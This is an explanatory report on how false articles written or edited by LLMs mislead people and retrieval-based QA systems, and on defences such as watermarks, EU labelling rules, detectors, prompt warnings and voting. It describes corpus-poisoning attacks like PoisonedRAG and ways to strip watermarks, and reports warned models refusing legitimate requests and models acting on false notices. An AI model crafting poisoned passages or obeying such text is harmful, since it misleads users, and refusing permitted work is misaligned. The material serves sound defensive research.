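A simple warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent, but its rate of correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89 to 48 percent. Four of the five models are small and open, and each gave only one response per notice and condition, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading chatbots.

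Asking people or models whether they trust a text is a poor substitute for measuring what they do after reading it. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, more readers agreed with the original propaganda's claims than found the articles trustworthy. Wan, Wallace and Klein found almost no relation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph on its own and how often the model sided with that paragraph over a conflicting one.

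### When one article can serve both audiences

A false article written like ordinary news can persuade both people and models when few other pages discuss the subject. Suppose the Port Ellery developer publishes a report under the headline "Council votes to close library". Residents learn the supposed news from the headline, which also closely matches what they would ask a chatbot. Fluent prose, a date and a named official make the report look professional to people, and similar details made fabricated evidence more persuasive to models. A well-known newspaper's logo could also help persuade both.

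The form of a news report may also directly make a model more likely to accept a text. When Kanaan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether texts were credible and worth sharing, it accepted 90 percent of third-person reports but only 45 percent of instructions to the reader about the same event.

The two aims conflict when a false article has to compete with many accurate pages. The developer could then repeat the claim or add the question in several wordings, which would make the article easier to retrieve but stranger to residents. The tuned, random-looking strings of characters in the PoisonedRAG experiments are an extreme case, since they were easy to retrieve but meaningless to people.

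An article can also persuade people but not machines. A story about half-empty shelves and a worried librarian could make residents fear that their library will close, even if it never says the council voted to close it. A chatbot asked about the vote might not retrieve the story, and if it did, the story would not directly answer the question.

A writer with a website seldom has to choose between writing for people and writing for machines, because an LLM can produce a second version for a few cents. The developer can promote the news report to residents and put the list of restatements on a page that few of them will visit. He has to choose when he wants to place a text somewhere he doesn't control, such as a real newspaper or Wikipedia. An editor there would reject the list, so the developer would have to write for people first.

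## Defences for readers and for QA systems

Defences exist at the points where a model writes a false article, where someone publishes it, and where a person reads it or a QA system retrieves it and answers from it. The earliest defence, refusal by the model, rarely stops a request that looks like ordinary editing, so much depends on the later defences.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When two words fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and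 check whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

The evidence grows with the length of the text. Suppose, for illustration, that unmarked text agrees with the key on half of its free choices and marked text on 60 percent. Over n free choices, the excess in standard deviations is about

(0.6 − 0.5) × 2√n

With 100 choices the score is 2, which about one unmarked text in 44 would reach by chance. With 400 choices it is 4, which only about one in 30,000 would reach.

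Factual writing leaves a watermark fewer word choices to influence. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark cannot affect the next word. Anthropic says the same problem arises in proofreading, where nearly all the words are the user's own. A REVISE article also leaves the model few choices, because the attacker supplies the false answer and asks for as few changes as possible. The watermark is therefore weakest when most of the article is genuine.

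Editing also weakens it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI can detect its watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages when it aims for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the figure is 17 percent. A steep fall is to be expected if OpenAI's design resembles Anthropic's. When the number for each word depends on the h words before it, changing one word also spoils the check on the next h. If someone changes a share c of the words at random, the share that a detector can still check is

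(1 − c)^(h + 1)

With a quarter of the words changed and h at 3, this is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent.

A detected watermark shows only that a particular company's model probably helped produce the text, not whether the model wrote it or heavily edited it. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text may trigger detection even if Claude only proofread or translated it. Translation is more likely than proofreading to do so, because Claude chooses every word of a translation.

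The Next Web (2026) objects that the watermark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate", and that Anthropic has published no false positive or false negative rates. The first objection is right about propagandists, because a thorough rewrite removes the pattern, and John Mark Dougan's network probably runs modified open models on its own servers, where no company can enforce a watermark. But detecting honest users' text is still useful, because they are the source of GENREAD errors. Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer in good faith has no reason to disguise it, and a QA system that detected the watermark could treat the page as unchecked model output instead of an independent source. The system would need access to many companies' detectors, because each company has its own key.

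### Signed files

Images and documents can carry an explicit record of their origin. When Claude produces a file of a supported type, Anthropic attaches a signed note to the file's metadata saying that Claude made or processed it. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use to record where an image came from.

This would help with fake *Tagesschau* graphics like those in CORRECTIV's test, as long as the note stayed attached. The note is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it. A broadcaster could also sign its own images so that viewers could confirm the real ones. A missing signature would be suspicious only if the broadcaster signed all its images and viewers checked.

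Free-form text can't carry metadata (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026), so C2PA can't show where an article's wording came from once someone copies it to a web page. Even a file with a valid signature can contain false content, because the signature only identifies the tool or organisation behind the file.

### What EU law requires

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, and people who use the systems professionally must visibly label certain published text. The dates below cover both the Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply.

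| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice. |
| 2 August 2026 | The labelling duty starts, as does the marking duty for AI systems new to the market. |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before 2 August. |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the Code must have a way for detection to work across companies. |

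The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law (text on EUR-Lex) that gives providers of existing systems four extra months to adapt. All the duties in Article 50 that apply to generated news are therefore now in force.

The labelling duty covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health and public administration, so it would cover a report on the Port Ellery library vote. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a publisher can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text or a responsible editor controls it. A spelling check is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

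The exemption for reviewed text makes the label more informative. If publishers comply, a label means roughly that nobody competent has checked the article, and GENREAD errors are most likely to survive in unchecked articles.

The law also excludes personal, non-professional use, but the limits of this exclusion are uncertain. The Commission's page gives deepfakes made and shared on social media in a personal capacity as an example of excluded use. But the law firm William Fry reports that the exclusion is narrow under the Commission's guidelines and would not cover a deepfake shared to criticise a local politician. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty to label it, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve existing labels.

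Under the Code, providers must watermark text of 200 tokens (about 150 words) or more. Most news articles are that long, but many social media posts are shorter. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the Code. Search Engine Journal lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers. Detection tools must generally be free, but PLMJ reports that the Code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists because it is less reliable. A Port Ellery resident might therefore have no tool for checking the developer's article.

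OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to detection first. CEPA notes that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement and that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text.

The main objection to labelling is that propagandists can ignore it, especially if they work in a country where EU authorities can't collect a fine. Even an accurate label may not work as intended. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, a ChatGPT byline did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence, and AI labels can make people doubt true headlines.

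### Detecting machine-written text

If no watermark or label identifies an article as machine-written, a program can still look for signs of this in the text. Pan and colleagues proposed adding such a detector to a QA system, so that it could discard generated passages before answering.

They trained a RoBERTa detector to distinguish generated passages from human-written ones. The data were the ten passages that DPR ranked highest for each of the 1,500 Wikipedia questions. They trained the detector on the 12,000 passages for the first 80 percent of questions and tested it on the remaining 3,000. They trained a second version instead on an existing collection of Wikipedia-style text by GPT-3, chosen to match the test passages in genre, topic and length.

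| Training data | CTRLGEN | REVISE | REIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.7 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 64.8 | 50.7 | 52.6 |

These are AUROC scores, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The detector was nearly perfect on two cases with familiar data, but close to guessing on REVISE and REIT with unfamiliar data, even though GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are closely related models. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* concludes that the good results are unrealistic because a defender rarely knows which model an attacker will use. The experiment did not include GENREAD.

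REVISE passages were the hardest to detect with either kind of training, presumably because a human wrote much of each one. REIT lists look strange to people, but a detector trained on encyclopedia entries did little better than chance on them because its training data contained nothing similar.

Where a system runs the detector also matters. Suppose a detector recognises every generated passage and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. Running it on the whole Wikipedia corpus would flag 210,000 genuine passages along with about 1,700 from CTRLGEN, so less than 1 percent of the flagged passages would be generated. If the system checks only the ten passages it retrieves for each question, it loses about one genuine passage every ten questions, which is much more acceptable.

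Commercial detectors such as Pangram work without the AI companies' watermark keys. Anthropic describes them as looking for habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". These habits can change with each new model, so the detectors face a version of the problem that Pan and colleagues found.

### Why machine authorship is poor evidence of falsehood

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, "generated" was a fair substitute for "false", because the genuine passages came from a Wikipedia copy made in 2018, before people used LLMs to write articles. On today's web, accurate articles may be machine-written too. How much a detector's alarm should raise suspicion depends on how common this is:

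odds of falsehood after an alarm = odds before × P(alarm | false) / P(alarm | true)

An alarm from a detector of LLM-written text becomes weaker evidence that an article is false as LLMs write a larger share of true articles, even if the detector stays equally accurate. Suppose the detector is perfect and LLMs write 90 percent of false articles. If they also write 10 percent of true articles, an alarm multiplies the odds that an article is false by 9. If they write 60 percent of true articles, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

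A QA system that discarded all machine-written text would lose many accurate pages and still keep the falsehoods that people wrote.

### Asking a model whether an article is true

A detector can instead try to judge truth directly. Chen and Shu asked LLMs with no task-specific training whether false texts were factual. They argue that this is more realistic than training a classifier, since reliable labels are hard to collect when people struggle to recognise generated falsehoods. The table shows the share of false texts that GPT-4 recognised as false. ChatGPT produced the generated texts from the same PolitiFact falsehoods.

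| False text | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (PolitiFact) | 48.6% | 62.6% |
| Paraphrased | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Rewritten in a more convincing style | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Expanded from the opening sentences | 22.0% | 41.6% |

GPT-4 did worse with each step away from the original wording, much as the human evaluators did with rewriting and expansion. Reasoning helped on every kind of text but did not remove the difference between them. GPT-4 recognised 10 percent of hallucinated news, about the same as the human evaluators, and ChatGPT recognised none.

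The subject mattered even more than the style. When asked directly, GPT-4 recognised 52.7 percent of human-written falsehoods about COVID-19 but only 3.8 percent of false celebrity gossip. The much weaker Llama 2 7B recognised 34.6 percent of the gossip. Llama may have had a stronger tendency to label texts false, since it's unlikely to contain more information about celebrities. The experiment can't test for that tendency because it included no true texts.

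These models are old. A newer one would know more facts, but it still couldn't tell from an article's wording alone how a council voted last night. Giving the detector web search solves this only if it finds good evidence. Wei and colleagues warn that fact-checking programs that retrieve documents can be misled in the same way as the QA systems they are supposed to protect.

### Preparing readers

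Some researchers try to make people more resistant to falsehoods before they meet them. This method, called inoculation, warns people and shows them a weakened example of a misleading claim along with its refutation. Kanaan and colleagues cite studies in which inoculation worked on people and explain why they were drawn to it as a defence for models.

The evidence that training helps readers resist manipulation is stronger than the evidence that it helps them recognise false news. A short lesson can teach someone to notice loaded language or a dubious appeal to authority. But Huang, McKeown and their colleagues found propaganda techniques in only about a third of the false articles they read, and an LLM can easily write in a calm, informative style. For example, a REVISE article about a vaccine trial may contain one wrong number and no manipulative language.

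Nor does a warning have to make people better at judging. Spearing and colleagues' warning about AI lowered trust in AI-generated information without significantly weakening the misleading article. A trial of reader training should therefore include true articles and measure discrimination, as in Spitale and colleagues' data:

benefit = discrimination after training − discrimination without training

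If trained readers reject 20 percent more false articles and also 20 percent more true ones, in percentage points, the benefit is zero.

The test should also come weeks or months later, because a resident who learns about manipulation in spring may not see the developer's article until autumn. An effect that fades within days would not help her. Another reason to keep sessions short is that long runs of judgments may tire readers and make them less accurate.

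Teaching people to check other sources may be more useful than teaching them to inspect the text. People in *Synthetic Web* could search for other articles, and the false one seldom misled them. A resident can settle the library question by checking the council's minutes, but not by studying the article's prose. This advice depends on the minutes being online and the resident thinking the question is worth checking.

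### Warning the QA system

A QA system can also defend itself while it answers. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests five such defences:

- rewriting the question before the search, to reduce its overlap with a false passage
- telling the model to be sceptical
- filtering out passages that don't fit the others or the model's own knowledge
- splitting the passages into groups and voting
- having the model reconcile the passages with what it already knows

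All five defences act after the false document has entered the corpus. The third and fifth also depend on what the model learned in training, so they offer little help with events that happened after training.

The easiest defence to set up is a warning to the model. Pan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that a small share of the passages might be designed to mislead it. The next table shows its exact match scores on the Wikipedia questions with DPR as the retriever, with the relative change from the undefended system in brackets. The caption of the original table names FiD as the baseline, but the scores are those of GPT-3.5 in the main experiment.

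| Case | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLGEN | 30.07 | 32.53 (+8%) | 33.33 (+11%) |
| REVISE | 27.33 | 25.47 (−7%) | 30.67 (+12%) |
| REIT | 23.67 | 23.67 (0%) | 29.00 (+23%) |

With the warning, GPT-3.5 answered 37 more of the 1,500 questions correctly under CTRLGEN, 28 fewer under REVISE and the same number under REIT. Pan and colleagues suggest that its training had included few tasks of this kind. A warning also doesn't identify which text is false. Under REVISE, where the false passage shares most of its details with a real report, the model may well have treated the real report as the false one.

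Newer models often respond to warnings, but Kanaan and colleagues' experiments with false notices showed that warned models may also complete fewer legitimate requests. Adding worked examples of misleading text and their refutations, as in human inoculation, was no more effective than the simple warning. Reminding a model of the credibility rating it had just given sometimes worked better than the warning. The reminder cut harmful actions by Gemma 2 9B from 83 to 56 percent, compared with 79 percent for the warning, but made no difference to Qwen3 14B.

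Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, where the correct response to a false notice was to refuse. Afterwards the models carried out fewer harmful requests from real attacks they had not seen. The protection was weaker when nobody asked the model for a credibility rating first, and most people using such a system would not ask for one.

For research agents, an instruction to verify sources and a second agent that checks the finished report both helped, but neither removed the problem.

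### Splitting the passages and voting

Pan and colleagues' third defence keeps a false passage from influencing how the model reads all the others. The system divides the retrieved passages into k groups according to their relevance to the question. The reader model answers from each group separately, which gives the answers a₁ to aₖ, and the system returns the most common one:

aᵥ = argmax over aⱼ of Σ I(aᵢ = aⱼ), summing over i = 1, …, k

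I is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 when they differ. The formula counts, for each answer, how many groups gave it.

For example, five groups answer the question about Anthony Fauci's vaccine target. The correct answer is 70 percent, but every polluted group answers 50 percent.

| Group | One polluted group | Three polluted groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 70 percent | 50 percent |
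| 3 | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| 5 | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Result | 70 percent wins, 4 to 1 | 50 percent wins, 3 to 2 |

In the first column, a REIT list could repeat the falsehood ten times within its group and still get only one vote. This may be why voting helped most against REIT, where GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 355 to 435. Voting gives no protection in the second column. An undefended model might have favoured the two genuine groups because their evidence was better, but the formula does not account for the quality of evidence.

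An attacker may need fewer than three groups if the honest ones word their answers differently. Suppose two groups give the false answer "50 percent" and the other three answer "70 percent", "70 to 75 percent" and "at least 70 percent". The false answer wins with two votes against one for each of the others, because the formula counts only identical answers together. A practical system has to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing.

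Voting did better than the warning in all three cases. GPT-3.5 had scored 37.13 on a clean corpus, and voting regained only 46 percent of the lost points under CTRLGEN, 34 percent under REVISE and 40 percent under REIT.

The main objection to voting is the computation it requires, which rises in proportion to the number of passages because each group needs its own call to the model. A group of low-ranked passages may also contain no answer, in which case the model's vote for that group is a guess. Pan and colleagues' comparison does not show how many correct answers voting loses when the corpus contains no false articles, as is the case for most questions.

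### Certified voting

Voting usually helps when false passages are few. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) turns this into a guarantee with RobustRAG. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap, has the model answer from each, and combines the answers to limit the influence of any one group.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a plain vote. If each passage belongs to one group, m false passages can corrupt at most m groups. Suppose the correct answer gets v₁ votes from clean passages and the next most common answer gets v₂. Each corrupted group can take one vote from the correct answer and give it to the other, so the correct answer still wins if

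v₁ − m > v₂ + m, or m < (v₁ − v₂) / 2

In the Fauci example, five clean groups would vote 5 to 0 for 70 percent. The limit is 2.5, so the correct answer still wins against any two false passages, but three can defeat it. With ten groups and a clean vote of 8 to 1, the correct answer still wins against any three false passages.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker writes. Unlike a test against known attacks, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet as well as REVISE articles and REIT lists. But it holds only for questions that the system would answer correctly by a sufficient margin from clean passages, and only up to the stated number of false passages. It also doesn't verify that the real number is within that limit.

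Open-ended answers complicate the vote because correct answers can be worded differently. If the question is which mountain is the highest, "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all correct. RobustRAG therefore has two algorithms for combining free text, and its guarantee depends on these algorithms as well as on the grouping.

Isolating passages from one another lowers accuracy, most of all on questions whose answers combine several sources. If one passage gives the date of the Port Ellery meeting and another names the person who chaired meetings on that date, a model given only one of them can't answer. Larger groups of passages keep more evidence together, but a single false passage then affects a larger share of it.

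Majority voting is harder to apply to retrieval. As *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains, its guarantees cover a single decision, whereas a retriever returns several documents, so a false document only has to be among them, not ranked first. Returning only the top document would restore the guarantee but could severely reduce answer quality.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples overlapping subsets of the retrieved passages and combines the model's internal representations of them instead of its written answers. Its standard test retrieves eight passages, makes 20 percent of them false (rounded down to one), and draws subsets of three. Of the 56 possible subsets, 21 contain the false passage, so most are clean. With two false passages, 36 would contain at least one. A method that combines overlapping subsets can therefore draw mostly subsets that contain a false passage, even when most of the retrieved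 passages are true.

Other defences try to remove the false passages first. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for passages whose representations inside a second model lie far from the rest, and its guarantee holds only if most retrieved passages are honest. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead looks for suspicious clusters of similar passages. It is weaker when there are only a few false passages, because they don't form a clear cluster. It may also discard honest passages that agree closely, such as copies of one news agency report printed in twenty newspapers.

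The honest-majority assumption is reasonable for a question about Shakespeare but doubtful for one about the library in Port Ellery, where the developer can publish five pages and the council may have published one. PoisonedRAG's five added texts made up 96 percent of the passages its model received on one set of questions, so no method that trusts the majority could have been relied on. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. If many people publish the same wrong answer from the same chatbot, each copy counts as a separate vote.

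### Weighting sources by reliability

A careful person wouldn't give five anonymous pages more weight than the council's minutes. A QA system can follow the same principle by giving each group or source a weight wᵢ:

aᵥ = argmax over aⱼ of Σ wᵢ I(aᵢ = aⱼ)

If the minutes have a weight of 6 and each of the developer's pages has a weight of 1, the correct answer wins by 6 to 5, although five of the six sources are false.

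*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds a defence for web search on this idea. It uses reliability information that a search engine already supplies, such as a page's rank. For a small number of documents, it selects a large set that do not contradict each other, with preference for the more reliable ones. For larger collections, it samples documents according to their weights and combines the answers. Both versions have provable guarantees under stated assumptions, including some about the reliability signal.

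If a QA system weights pages by a trust signal such as search rank, that signal is an obvious target for attackers. A false page that ranks highly would be given more weight, and operators already borrow the names of real outlets or take over expired web addresses. Weighting also doesn't protect against a GENREAD error that a good newspaper publishes by mistake, because the newspaper's reputation would make the error more influential.

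It fails more completely when the reliable sources have published nothing on the question, which is the simplest form of a data void. Suppose the council has not yet published its minutes. The correct answer then has a weight of 0 and the false one has a weight of 5. Reducing the weight of the developer's pages to 0.1 each lowers the false answer's total to 0.5, which is still higher than 0.

The remedy is to set a minimum weight and have the system decline to answer below it. With a minimum of 4 and weights of 0.1, the chatbot would tell the resident that it had found no reliable report of the vote. It would say the same if a new local blog had accurately reported the vote, so the rule delays true news from unknown sources as well as false news. NewsGuard's audits showed that chatbots have instead become less likely to decline to answer.

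When no other source addresses a false story, a fact-check can fill the gap, and chatbots often correct themselves after one appears. If the story is about a small town's library, the most practical defence may be for the council to publish the result promptly on a page that search engines can read, so that residents can check it and QA systems that weight their sources can take it into account.

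### The defences and the four cases

In the table, figures for detectors are AUROC scores, and figures for warnings and voting are relative changes in exact match.

| Defence | GENREAD: accidental error | CTRLGEN: article around a falsehood | REVISE: altered real article | REIT: falsehood restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Useful if the publisher leaves the text unedited | Fails after a rewrite or with an unmarked model | Weak, because few words are the model's own | Limited by the short text; fails with an unmarked model |
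| Legal label | Works if honest publishers comply | A propagandist can ignore it | A propagandist can ignore it | A propagandist can ignore it |
| Machine-text detector, familiar data | Not tested | 99.7 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Machine-text detector, unfamiliar data | Not tested | 64.8 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Preparing readers | Little to notice in a plausible wrong detail | May help if the text uses manipulative techniques | Little to notice in a mostly true article | Seldom needed, because the target is a machine |
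| Warning in the prompt | Not tested | +8% | −7% | 0% |
| Splitting and voting | Not tested | +11% | +12% | +23% |
| Certified voting | Holds if few retrieved passages share the error | Holds up to a fixed number of false passages | Holds up to a fixed number of false passages | Holds up to a fixed number of false passages |
| Source weighting | Fails if a trusted outlet publishes the error | Works if a reliable source gives the true answer | Works if a reliable source gives the true answer | Works if a reliable source gives the true answer |
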